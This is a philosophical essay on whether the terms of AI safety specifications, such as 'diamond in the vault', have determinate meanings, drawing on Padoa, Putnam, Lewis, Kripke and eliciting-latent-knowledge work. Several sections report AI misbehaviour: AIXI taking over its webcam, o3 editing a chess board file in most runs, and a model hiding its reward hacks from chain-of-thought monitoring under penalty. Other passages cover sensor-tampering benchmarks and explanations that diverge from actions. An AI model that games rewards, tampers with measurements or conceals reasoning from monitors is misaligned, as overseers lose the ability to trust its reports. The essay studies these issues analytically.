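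In 1953, the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved the converse for first-order theories. If no two structures of the kind Padoa described exist, the theory implies an explicit definition of the term. Together, the two results show that a term is undefinable exactly when there is such a pair. (Beth's theorem can fail if we consider only finite structures. But for a fixed, finite set of named objects, we can always write the definition ourselves, by listing the sensor readings that go with the diamond's presence.)

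The camera therefore leaves a fact open if and only if two permitted situations produce the same image but differ on that fact. For example, it settles whether at least one of the diamond and the screen is in the vault, because this is true exactly when the middle pixel is bright.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes the same limitation for goals. Its example is AIXI, a theoretical agent with enormous computing power that considers every computable explanation of how its actions lead to its sense inputs. We know which part of each explanation corresponds to the output of its webcam, but we have no general way to find the part, if any, that represents diamonds. We can therefore give AIXI goals about webcam images but not about diamonds. If we ask it for images of diamonds, it can take control of the webcam and show it pictures of diamonds.

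Another approach is to define the goal in terms of the hidden state of the world. Arbital describes a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms and aims to maximise the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Pictures of diamonds do not satisfy this goal. But the real universe contains nuclei and quantum fields, so none of the agent's explanations represents it directly. The simplest explanation that fits the evidence is that a huge computer made of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the computer.

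The specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues describe also refer to hidden states. A verifier can use In(d) whether or not it is definable from the camera's output and, if the world model includes screens, can calculate the probability that a thief brings one. Undefinability matters for the parts of the system that depend on observations alone, including the run-time monitor and any learned predicate whose labels come from people watching video.

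### Adding a weight sensor

Suppose we put a scale under the diamond, with a lamp that comes on when something of the diamond's weight rests on the scale. The screen doesn't touch the scale. If only the diamond can turn on the lamp, vaults A and B no longer produce all the same observations, because the lamp is on in A and off in B. We can then define "diamond present" as the lamp being on.

But a thief might bring a lump of glass that weighs the same as the diamond. We then have to add the glass to the domain and change the axiom so that either the diamond or the glass turns on the lamp. This allows a third vault, C, with the screen in front of the lens and the glass on the scale.

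| Vault | Contents | Middle pixel | Lamp | In(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Diamond | Bright | On | True |
| B | Screen | Bright | Off | False |
| C | Screen and glass | Bright | On | False |

A and C agree on every observation, so "diamond present" is undefinable again. Only the world model has changed, not the sensors. Whether a set of sensors is enough therefore depends on what tricks are possible, which is an empirical question rather than a logical one.

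We could add an X-ray scanner and look for a fourth vault in which all three sensors give misleading readings. Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because they worry that a sufficiently sophisticated plan would get past them all. They also think it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

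Something can be known in practice even if it cannot be defined, because a definition has to be right in every permitted situation, while evidence only has to be right nearly always. If thieves bring both a screen and a matching piece of glass on one day in a million, a bright pixel and a glowing lamp are excellent evidence that the diamond is there. They become much worse evidence when a powerful system chooses plans based on predicted sensor readings, because it may steer towards vault C.

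### What kind of nonuniqueness is this?

The three vaults give the logical diagnosis some support. No amount of camera footage, and no set of sentences about it, can distinguish A from B, because more recording only adds sentences in the same vocabulary. This theorem about a formal language also applies to real safety measures, since a system that people train and monitor only through a camera gets no information that separates "the diamond is present" from "the camera shows a diamond".

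But the symbols have the same meanings in A and B, where d names the diamond and In means being in the vault. A and B are different situations described under one interpretation, and the owner still has the diamond in only one of them. The 24 interpretations of the shelf changed what the symbols meant but kept the truth value of every sentence. Here In(d) changes from true to false, so this is underdetermination rather than indeterminacy.

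The argument doesn't depend on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem either. The first two vaults contain only four objects, and the trick would work just as well if the axioms fixed the size of the domain.

A follower of Putnam could try to explain the difference between the vaults as a difference of meaning. If camera footage alone gave "in the vault" its meaning, Putnam's construction could make In(d) true even in vault B by reading the phrase as "on camera". That assumption is false for an owner who has seen and held the diamond and used the word "diamond" elsewhere. It is more plausible for a reporter that learns only from labelled video. Even then, the two meanings give different answers once someone checks a vault like B, while the permuted interpretations still give the same answers.

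### A 2026 impossibility proof

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no AI system can be fully general and also remain certifiably safe as it modifies itself. Part of the argument concerns verifiers with a "restricted observational vocabulary". This vocabulary is a set of inputs fixed in advance, and the verifier bases its verdict only on how a machine behaves on those inputs. The problem differs from that of the camera, despite the similar wording, because the vocabulary is not a set of predicates.

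The proof uses Padoa's construction with two machines instead of two vaults. The second machine misbehaves on one input outside the set and acts like the first on all others. The verifier observes the same behaviour from both, so if it approves the first, it also approves the second.

However, the result is too strong as stated, because Gumbau Mezquita claims it for every requirement that some machines meet and others do not. Suppose the only requirement is that the guard sends the signal to lock the door when it receives the alarm signal. If a verifier tests only the alarm signal, safety is definable from what it observes, because the machine's behaviour on other inputs cannot violate the requirement. The proof needs the assumption that the machine can violate the requirement on some input that the verifier does not test.

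The same assumption is missing from a later theorem in the paper. According to that theorem, for any verifier that tests finitely many inputs at each stage and approves every machine that passes, a series of self-modifying machines can be approved at every stage while always violating the requirement on some untested input. Both results are correct once the assumption is added, and most interesting requirements satisfy it.

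A more serious limitation is that these verifiers can only observe what a machine does. According to the paper, any verifier that finishes in finite time must be of this kind, because it cannot inspect infinitely many inputs. But a verifier can also read the machine's program. If the program ignores its input and always sends the signal to lock the door, a proof of one or two lines covers every possible input. Rice's theorem, which the paper uses elsewhere, shows that no algorithm can answer such questions correctly for every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, or write programs that make the proof easy. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI have this sort of verification in mind.

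The proofs also rely on fixing the test inputs first and then building a machine around them. A verifier could instead choose inputs at random once the machine is finished. If the machine passed all of 3,000 independent tests, we could be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand inputs chosen in the same way. This has some value, though it is much weaker than a proof and does not protect against someone who searches for the rare bad input. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that whether a real system ever falls into the gap is an empirical question.

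The paper mentions the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem only in a separate discussion of which logic to use for safety proofs, and its result about observation does not depend on the theorem. That result makes precise the familiar point that tests can miss whatever they do not cover. It gives no reason to think that the words in a specification lack a definite meaning.

### Looking for tampering in a model's own computation

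*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem of a camera that shows a false image through experiments. It introduces four text datasets in which several measurements are supposed to indicate whether something happened. In the simplest, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and the diamond is an item in the list. The program runs code for a robber and a protector, then measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness among the items in the vault and checks whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

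In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while the protector has rewritten the other two measurements so that they always indicate a diamond. All three measurements then indicate a diamond that isn't there, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. This case corresponds to vault C, with its screen and lump of glass.

Each version of this collection has 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements are always correct, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 per cent are fake positives and 40 per cent real positives. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector that could tell real positives from fake ones without using any true labels from the untrusted examples.

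One of their techniques looks for signs of tampering. When the measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise these cases. They hoped it would also react to successful tampering, where the measurements all agree.

The results were mixed:

- On the Python vaults, four techniques did better than the simple baselines. The text of the paper says that none came close to a probe trained on the true labels, while its summary table says that all four did.
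- On stories about an AI system that may deceive an auditor about its profits, the probe for signs of tampering did best but was far from perfect. A probe trained on the true labels was almost perfect.
- On a collection about whether computer programs are correct, no technique did much to close the gap, partly because the model could hardly predict the measurements in the first place.

On the stories, probes trained only on the trusted examples did significantly worse than chance, tending to rate fake positives above real ones. This is a small-scale example of the worry about the reporter, since learning from answers to easy cases did not produce correct answers to hard ones.

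In Padoa's terms, the three measurements do not define whether the diamond is in the vault, because a real and a fake positive can agree on all of them. But the model reads the whole program, which is enough to work out where the diamond went. A model trained on the true labels easily learned to do this. The fact was therefore available in a richer vocabulary than the measurements, and the difficulty was picking it out without labels showing which examples were fake.

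This work is now mostly of historical interest. The largest model had 7 billion parameters. The researchers invented the tampering themselves, and they describe the Python vault as the least realistic of their collections. Newer systems have found ways to tamper on their own.

### Cheating in current models

Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The researchers told several models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they cannot beat. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly. It hacked its environment in 88 per cent of its runs, sometimes by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36 per cent of its 123 runs.

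Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. It differs somewhat from deceiving a camera, because a computer game has no physical board behind the file, so a model that edits the file really does change the position. The final position doesn't show whether the players reached it by legal moves. A fair game and an unfair one can end in the same position, so defining "won fairly" requires more than the final position. The full record of the game is enough, and a referee who kept one would have no trouble interpreting "fairly".

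More recent models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

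Such findings depend on how researchers detect the cheating. One method is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but Dragan and Popa describe how this can go wrong. In one Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

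*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61 per cent figure refers to how often terms related to hacking appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

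We can roughly combine these figures by treating the features of the solutions as a count of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 by the end. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved.

The written reasoning is like the camera in the vault. It was a fairly good guide to what the model was doing at first, but the penalty then changed what it showed without stopping the hacks. Google's researchers discovered this without a new interpretation of "reward hacking". They compared the reasoning with the solutions themselves, much as an owner who doubts the camera can open the vault.

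## Do causes, sensors and training settle what a specification refers to?

An owner who opens the vault learns whether her diamond is there, provided that "diamond" means something definite when she uses it. A follower of Quine or Putnam will ask where that meaning comes from, and will treat each sensor, label or causal connection offered in reply as one more thing to interpret. This is the relocation argument, according to which grounding moves the indeterminacy of a specification without removing it. We can set it out in steps:

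1. A formal specification does not by itself determine what its symbols refer to.
2. Whatever we add to determine this, such as causes, sensors, labelled examples or use, needs interpreting too.
3. Something that needs interpreting cannot determine what anything else refers to until something determines its own interpretation.
4. So nothing we add ever determines what the specification refers to.
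5. A guarantee gives no assurance about the world if its terms have no determinate reference.
6. So no proof about a specification can assure us that a system is safe.

The permutation theorem establishes the opening premise. The interim conclusion at step 4 follows because any list of additions is finite, and the last item would need interpreting like the rest. The doubtful claims are that everything offered as grounding needs interpreting, and that a guarantee needs determinate reference.

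### Just more theory

Putnam anticipated the objection that causation fixes what words refer to. On a causal theory of reference, "cat" refers to cats because cats, not dogs, stand in the right causal relation to our uses of the word. In the vault, d would refer to the diamond because light from the diamond produced the frames that engineers labelled d. Putnam replied that the causal theory is just more theory, because it adds sentences in which "causes" needs an interpretation as much as "cat" does.

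The shelf with the diamond, the egg and the camera illustrates the reply. Let Causes(x, y) mean that x causes the picture that y produces. On the intended interpretation, this holds only of ⟨diamond, camera⟩. The permutation that sends the diamond to the egg and the camera to the shelf turns this pair into ⟨egg, shelf⟩. Causes(d, c) is still true, although d now names the egg, c names the shelf, and shelves don't produce pictures. If we add a sentence that says names refer to whatever causes the frames labelled with them, the permutation will reinterpret that sentence too.

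The philosopher Michael Devitt answered Putnam in 1983 and returned to the subject in *On Determining Reference* (Devitt 1997). He explains that a causal theorist claims that causes fix reference, not that the sentence "causes fix reference" does. If someone asks what fixes the reference of the word "causes", she again appeals to causes, in this case the causal history of that word. Putnam described this position accurately ("the realist claims that reference is fixed by causation itself"), but Devitt complains that Putnam then repeated his objection without addressing the position.

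*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) extends the answer to any constraint on reference, causal or not. If C is the constraint, an interpretation has to "conform to C itself" rather than make our account of C come out true. Similarly, if we reinterpret the sentence "the bolt holds the door shut" so that it is about eggs, the door will stay shut.

Lewis also explains why the dispute seems to go nowhere. The sceptic asks how words can refer, and the realist describes a constraint. The sceptic then asks how the words of that description refer. If the realist repeats her answer, she begs the question, and if she gives a new one, she faces the same challenge again. No answer can satisfy the sceptic under these rules, even if her first was correct and her words referred as it described. Lewis adds that Putnam's objection, if it worked, would also defeat accounts of reference that rely on supernatural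 powers of grasping objects, which Putnam left alone. He sees no reason why getting a cat into "the grasp of our noetic rays" should do more for reference than holding the cat.

The premise that all grounding needs interpreting therefore confuses the claim that a cause can be described in words that need interpreting with the claim that the cause has its effects only through that description. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) argues that if causation does fix reference, then a reinterpretation of "causation" is merely a misinterpretation.

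This defeats an argument that causes cannot fix reference, but it doesn't show that they do. Lewis is confident that some constraint exists mainly because he finds Putnam's conclusion incredible, and a committed sceptic won't share that reason.

Button (2013) carefully defends Putnam in *The Limits of Realism*. He directs the argument at the metaphysical realist, whom he calls the external realist. This realist thinks that even a perfectly tested theory might be false, and Button argues that this separates truth from all evidence. She can then hardly use evidence about cats and the word "cat" to explain how her words refer to things in the world, so she has to rely on something like magic. According to Button, anyone who worries that all appearances might deceive us must also worry that our thoughts have no content at all, and that second worry is incoherent. He also rejects the opposite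 view, that radical deception is impossible, and takes a position somewhere between the two.

An engineer need not be an external realist in this sense. She treats "the diamond causes the frames" as an ordinary hypothesis, which she can test by covering the diamond with a cloth. So even if Putnam's reply succeeds on Button's terms, it does not support the claim that her words lack reference.

### What is special about reference?

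By 1997 Devitt thought his original answer was incomplete. Suppose reference* is a relation that connects "Nana", the name of his cat, with Fido, his neighbour's dog, and connects "cat" with dogs. Almost everything has some causal connection with almost everything else, so with enough work a philosopher could probably construct a causal theory of reference* too. Someone who favours reference should be able to say why it matters more than reference*.

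Devitt answers that reference helps to explain what people do. A woman near Nana thinks "I love that cat" and strokes her. We can explain this by saying that her thought was about a cat, but the fact that it refers* to dogs explains nothing. Likewise, if someone correctly believes "if I do x, I will get y" and acts on it, she gets what "y" refers to. An owner who sends for d and finds a diamond in her hand has good reason to think that d does not name the egg.

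Putnam also objected that the egg stands in the permuted relation exactly when the diamond is on the shelf, so one might say that the camera responds to the one as much as to the other. Devitt doubts that these are the same event. Even if they were, he replies, the two objects would still have different causal relations to the word. Carrying the diamond into another room changes the camera's frames, while carrying the egg there does not.

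### Natural and unnatural referents

Lewis preferred a different constraint, taken from G. H. Merrill, on which some things are more eligible than others to be what our words refer to. Most collections of things are a jumble, and so are some single objects, such as one made up of the coffee in Lewis's cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Other collections, such as all the things with a certain electric charge, reflect a real similarity. Lewis calls these natural classes and counts them as more eligible. For Lewis, the intended interpretation is the one that best balances making our total theory true with giving our words eligible referents.

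The properties of fundamental physics are the most eligible, and other classes are less eligible the longer it takes to define them in terms of physics. The definition of "cat" would be very long, but that of a typical permuted predicate would be longer still. On this account, the predicate On refers to resting on rather than to the permuted relation.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz stresses that Lewis's naturalness constraint is supposed to make some sentences false that would otherwise have come out true. This matters more for safety than the choice between permuted readings, which all give every sentence the same truth value. Putnam's other construction could make a consistent theory of the vault true even after a theft, but under Lewis's constraint a consistent theory is no longer guaranteed to come out true. Philosophers dispute how large a role naturalness played in Lewis's own theory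 of meaning. Schwarz thinks it was much smaller than most readers suppose, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* defends a position in between.

Button finds the constraint uncomfortably like an article of faith. Two sets of properties might each be enough to describe the world completely, and nothing guarantees that our best theory has only one most eligible interpretation. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta reopened the dispute in 2018 with a more general challenge. Something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Dasgupta imagines people who build their theories from properties like this and have a matching idea of what makes a theory valuable. He asks what makes our preference for green objectively better than theirs for grue. Defenders of natural properties answer that the challenge relies on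 a mistaken idea of objectivity. Devitt's emphasis on explanation suggests another reply, but Dasgupta's people would presumably have their own standard of explanation too.

Even if natural properties exist, Lewis's proposal has two limits that matter for specifications. First, he expected some indeterminacy to remain. In a footnote he says that undetached rabbit parts seem "only a little, if any, less eligible" than rabbits. Naturalness therefore rules out Putnam's gerrymandered readings much more effectively than Quine's.

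The other limit is that the dangerous misreadings are often quite natural. "The camera shows a diamond" is a good property, and it may be easier to define than "the diamond is in the vault". Many terms that a safety specification needs, such as "harm" or "authorised visitor", refer to classes that depend on human purposes and laws. Diamond differs from glass in its crystal structure, but there is no similar difference between an authorised visitor and a burglar in a borrowed uniform.

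### Pixels, light or diamond

If causation fixes reference, we have to say which cause counts, because every use of a word has many. Putnam objected that distinguishing "the cause" from background conditions depends on our interests and not on the world. Devitt is willing to accept this, as long as nature provides some basis for distinguishing the relation between "cat" and cats from the relation between "cat" and dogs. He finds that assumption plausible, but admits he has "nothing interesting to say about the nature of causality" in support of it.

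Devitt also acknowledges what philosophers call the qua-problem. Whoever named the cat Nana was in causal contact with the whole cat, but also with part of her and with a brief stage of her life. People who learned the word "cat" from her were also in contact with a mammal. Devitt doubts that causal history alone can settle which of these a word refers to. Similarly, engineers who label pictures of a diamond may be teaching a network about that particular stone, about diamonds or about gems. Testing the network on a different diamond and then a ruby would show which of these its answers track, but no such test can separate diamonds from undetached diamond parts, because the two are always present together.

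A predicate trained on camera images also has a chain of causes at different distances, from the diamond to the light at the lens to the pixels. When the network outputs "yes", that might mean that the diamond is in the vault, that a certain pattern of light is reaching the lens, or that the pixels form a certain pattern. If someone interferes with the chain, one of these can be true while another is false.

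| Situation | Pixel pattern present | Light pattern at the lens | Diamond in the vault | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in clear view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, perfect photograph in front of the lens | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diamond gone, lens covered, recorded frames fed into the cable | Yes | No | No | Yes |

If the network's answer is about pixels, it is right every time. If it is about light, it is wrong for the recording. If it is about the diamond, it is wrong for both the photograph and the recording.

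We might say that the answer refers to the cause it tracks most reliably. That rule will always favour the nearest cause, because each extra step between a cause and the answer can fail. We could even conclude that the answer is about the activity in the network's second-to-last layer. The rule also makes error almost impossible, which is strange because a burglar alarm can give a false alarm.

The history of training seems to favour the diamond as the referent, because training selected weights that reproduced people's labels, and people chose those labels because they knew where the diamond was. But the pixel pattern and the light pattern were also there in every training image labelled "yes", so training rewarded a response to all three equally.

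Adding the scale under the diamond makes it slightly clearer what the network's answer refers to. The pixels and the current in the scale's lamp have little in common except that the diamond normally causes both. If the network responds to either, the diamond is the simplest single thing for its answer to be about. Someone who rejects that conclusion can still say the answer means "this pixel pattern or that current".

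Devitt's appeal to explanation supports two answers. We mention the pixels to explain why the network outputs "yes" for a photograph, but we mention the diamond to explain why engineers built the network, labelled its images and connected it to an alarm. It seems likely that nothing inside the network settles which of the two its output represents, and that the engineers settle it by using the output to stand for the diamond's presence. Jackson's designations work this way. By the engineers' standard, the photograph causes an error, even if the network correctly reports its pixels by another standard.

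What the network's own states represent may be indeterminate. But this is not the indeterminacy that the permutation theorem describes, because the three readings differ on whether "yes" is true in the bottom two rows of the table, and anyone can test the network with a photograph.

### Plus and quus

In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a problem about rules that does not depend on causes or on formal logic. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant quus, a function with the following definition:

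- If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y is the ordinary sum of x and y.
- Otherwise, x quus y is 5.

If you meant quus, you should have answered 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both plus and quus, so the sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

If you say that you learned a method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, the sceptic will suggest that by "count" you meant something that agrees with counting only for small heaps. This is the relocation argument again, since you are using one rule to interpret another. If you say instead that you were always disposed to answer 125, Kripke objects that you are also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, and that some numbers are too long for you to add in a lifetime. His main objection is that a disposition shows what you will answer, not what you should answer. Pointing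 to a calculator doesn't help, because it can break down too, and whether it has depends on what its designer meant it to compute.

Training a predicate involves the same mathematics. A camera with nine pixels, each black or white, can produce 2⁹ = 512 images. If engineers label 500 of them, the other 12 are unlabelled, and 2¹² = 4,096 rules agree with every label. If they label only 100, about 10¹²⁴ rules do. One of these might give the right answer for every image except the one produced by a particular burglar's torch.

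These figures raise two different worries. The first is underdetermination, which is about which of the 4,096 rules the trained network computes. Here we can easily resolve it by running the network on the other 12 images. Nobody can try every image from a real camera, but there is still a fact about what the network would answer for each one. The second worry, Kripke's, is about which rule the engineers meant their labels to illustrate. Running the network can't resolve that, because the network may have learned the wrong rule.

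Followers of Lewis usually reply that plus is a more natural function than quus, so it is the better interpretation of what you meant. A different response, which Kripke found in Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact about the individual that settles what she means. We say that someone means plus if her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when they don't, for example if she says that 68 + 57 is 5. If we apply this to engineers, the standard for what they mean would be the practice of a community that checks and corrects its members.

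Kripke's problem is more relevant to safety than the permutation argument. Plus and quus give different answers only in cases that nobody has yet considered, but a system that followed the wrong one would behave differently in those cases, and a guarantee about all future states has to cover them.

### What writers on AI have made of this

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use Quine's "gavagai" in *Concept Alignment* to argue that an AI system may use our words without sharing our concepts. One of their examples is a classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its pictures. They want researchers to align concepts before trying to align values.

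That example shows less than Quine claimed. A picture of a wolf on grass would expose the mistake, whereas Quine's rival translations fit everything a speaker could say. Rane and colleagues also propose judging whether people and machines understand each other by their shared conceptual structure, not by their use of language. Newman's objection would apply to structure alone, since the same structure fits many different sets of things, but they want to add sensory grounding and conversation. They note that two people can talk successfully about apples when one is thinking of a sweet red apple and the other of a sour green one. This kind of functional agreement is a sensible goal, and it doesn't require refuting Quine.

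Language models make the problem look worse because many of them have learned only from text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) traces learning from text to the idea that we can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. A sceptic might conclude that such a model captures how words relate to each other but has nothing that connects them to the world.

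Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the text itself has a history. Suppose Luke's only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a false sentence saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which Kurt Gödel actually did. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he refers to Peano, and says something false about him, because Luke's word belongs to a practice of using the name that goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be referring to anyone. A language model that learned "Peano" from the sentence may refer to him as Luke does. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this, because it depends on whether the model belongs to our linguistic community. They also allow that what a model refers to may be quite indeterminate if it was trained on text from many communities,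 though they think the same is true of people to a lesser extent.

If they are right, reference is easy to achieve and so does little for safety. They borrow an example from Putnam, who could not tell elms from beeches. He still refers to elms when he says "elm", because he defers to people who know about trees. By the same reasoning, a guard could refer to diamonds without being able to tell one from a piece of glass. Its reports would be about diamonds, but they would often be wrong. If one false sentence is enough for Luke to talk about Peano, then the fact that a system refers to something does not show that its statements about it are accurate.

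Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training on human feedback can help ground a model's words. People reward answers for being true, so this training can give some of the model's internal states the function of tracking the world. This is a version of the argument from training history, and it has the same weakness. People who saw only the camera's video would give the highest reward to Christiano and colleagues' human simulator.

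Some writers have concluded that Quine is irrelevant to AI safety. *Yet another way to think about the alignment problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how two agents with different models of the world might exchange symbols and agree on a plan. It originally included a paragraph on Quine's indeterminacy of translation. A reader objected that the thesis seemed absolute and had no effect on outward behavior. The author deleted the paragraph, agreeing that the thesis had "no tangible relationship to the alignment problem" except to confirm that nobody can be completely certain an AI system is safe.

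The reader had a point, since permuted interpretations do not change behaviour. The author's concession is less accurate, because it compares the problem to our inability to disprove solipsism, which treats indeterminacy as an extreme case of underdetermination. Deleting the paragraph may still have been right for the reader's reason.

*The Specification Trap* is about values, though it sounds closer to the relocation argument when it says that proposed escapes "relocate the trap rather than exit it". Its author, Austin Spizzirri, combines three ideas: that what people choose does not settle what they ought to choose, that human values conflict with no common measure, and that any fixed statement of values will fit badly in the new situations that AI creates. He argues that continual retraining doesn't help, because each update is another fixed statement with the same faults. All of this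 could be true even if every word in a specification had a determinate meaning, since a specification might refer unambiguously to a person's choices and still leave out what is good for her.

One part of Spizzirri's paper comes close to Kripke's problem. A developer trains a system to be "transparent", meaning that it gives clear explanations of its reasoning. Later the system learns to give clear explanations that don't match what it does. Spizzirri says that the concept has split in two, and that the original training could not have favoured either half because the distinction did not yet exist. One can doubt this, because most people who wanted a clear explanation would have said, if asked, that they wanted a true one. But there may be other words for which people would have had no answer.

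### Does a guarantee need determinate reference?

The relocation argument also assumes that a guarantee is worthless without determinate reference. Engineers can reply that a device can be reliable even if it is unclear what its states refer to. A mechanical thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms up and switches off the heating. Philosophers could debate whether the bend refers to the temperature of the air, the temperature of the strip or something else, but the room stays at 20 degrees either way. The owner needs the thermostat to work reliably, and she can check that without a theory of reference. In the same way, a vault guard needs to sound the alarm when someone takes the diamond, whatever its internal states refer to.

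The reply is correct about the machine's own states. It explains why an engineer can find out whether a predicate's answers are good enough without settling whether the predicate is "really" about pixels or diamonds. But we still need meaning to say what counts as a failure. The guard that ignores a theft concealed with a photograph also has a reliable disposition, because it always answers "yes" to a certain pattern of pixels. We can call this a failure only by a standard that refers to the diamond. Kripke's distinction between what someone will do and what she should do applies here too, since a complete list of a guard's dispositions would not show which were mistakes.

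The standard has to come from people, whose dispositions are also imperfect. A good glass replica might satisfy the owner for years. But if a jeweller tests the stone and finds that it is glass, the owner will say that she was wrong all along, not that "diamond" has changed its meaning. This willingness to accept correction partly answers Kripke's objection, because it distinguishes the answer she gives from the answer she would accept as correct. A sceptic can still ask which corrections are correct, but that doubt, like the one about reference, applies to every kind of assurance.

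The standard also doesn't have to be fully determinate, as long as it sorts the guard's actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Suppose Quine is right that nothing decides whether the owner means diamonds or undetached diamond parts. A thief who takes one takes the other, so the guard fails by both standards or by neither. We can therefore ignore an indeterminacy if all the readings it allows sort the system's possible actions in the same way.

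Some rival readings differ on whether a specification has been violated. Suppose a thief replaces the stone with another diamond of the same size and cut. An owner who wants her grandmother's diamond has lost it, but one who deals in diamonds and wants only a stone of that quality has lost nothing. The training pictures fit both wishes, so an engineer has to ask the owner which she has. This is harder when she has no answer because her past use of the word and her present wishes don't settle the matter. Counting such cases as violations helps only if someone first recognises that they are open, and a system that searches through thousands of unfamiliar plans may reach an open case before anyone has thought to ask about it.

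## Do learned predicates end up with unintended meanings in practice?

A proof's conclusion holds under every interpretation that makes its premises true, so an unintended interpretation doesn't invalidate the proof. But training a predicate means searching many possible rules for one that fits people's answers, and that rule may not be the one they had in mind. If the nonuniqueness that logicians describe causes practical problems anywhere, it should cause them in training. Experiments on trained networks now give some idea of when networks learn an unintended rule and whether this nonuniqueness explains why.

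### Scrambled dictionaries

In November 2022, a critic of work on eliciting latent knowledge described the problem in logical terms. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter that answers questions by reading a predictor's internal computation. The critic treats the teacher's answers as a set of sentences, the predictor's network as the source of a domain of objects, and the reporter as a dictionary that matches each word with something in the network. Training searches for a dictionary that makes the teacher's sentences true, but many dictionaries can do this. One that matches "diamond" with the network's representation of an egg might fit the answers as well as the intended dictionary does, and nothing in the network would correct the error.

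The critic concedes that more training answers will expose many of the scrambled dictionaries and that a penalty on complicated ones will remove others. A chance correlation between diamonds and eggs eventually breaks down, and two parts of the physical world are rarely similar enough for one to stand in for the other in every respect.

But two kinds of reporter could fit any amount of extra data from the same teacher. One finds the predictor's model of the teacher, if the predictor has one, and reports what the teacher would believe. The other works out what the teacher would answer and constructs an interpretation of the network that makes this answer true. The second is possible in principle because the proof of Gödel's completeness theorem includes a method for building a structure from any consistent set of sentences. This reporter could even change its interpretation from one question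 to the next.

However, deleting the construction step from the second reporter doesn't change its answers. The reporter that remains is the human simulator, which copies the teacher's mistakes when someone fools the camera. The critic anticipates this and suggests that training might find a way to build suitable interpretations without simulating the teacher first. The completeness theorem gives no evidence for that conjecture.

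How thoroughly a dictionary is scrambled also matters. Suppose one number in the predictor's network records whether the diamond is on the shelf, and another records whether the egg is. In a fully permuted dictionary, "diamond" refers to the egg and the meaning of "on" changes to compensate, so the answer to "Is the diamond on the shelf?" still depends on the first number. This dictionary gives the same answers as the intended one in every situation, including after a theft. With a half-scrambled dictionary, the answer depends on the second number instead. It matches the teacher's answer only when the diamond and the egg are both on the shelf or both off it, so it is wrong if a thief takes just the diamond.

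The permutation theorem guarantees that fully permuted dictionaries exist, but these are harmless. Partly permuted dictionaries are dangerous, though we can detect them by direct inspection, such as opening the vault. The theorem doesn't establish how many of these exist or which of them training will produce.

### A test that any rule can pass

One way to avoid copying human mistakes is to use no human answers. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed such a method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), for finding out what a language model represents as true. It relies on truths being logically consistent. For example, if "cats are mammals" is true, then its negation is false. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that consistency is too weak a test.

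The method starts with a yes-or-no question q, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two texts from it. One, x⁺, ends with "Yes", and the other, x⁻, ends with "No". Researchers run both through the language model and record its internal activity as lists of numbers. They then subtract the average of all the "Yes" lists from each "Yes" list, and do the same for the "No" lists, so that the last word itself does not dominate the result. A probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a list and converts it into a probability p that the text is true. Training chooses the weights that make the following loss, added up over all the questions, as small as possible:

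[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

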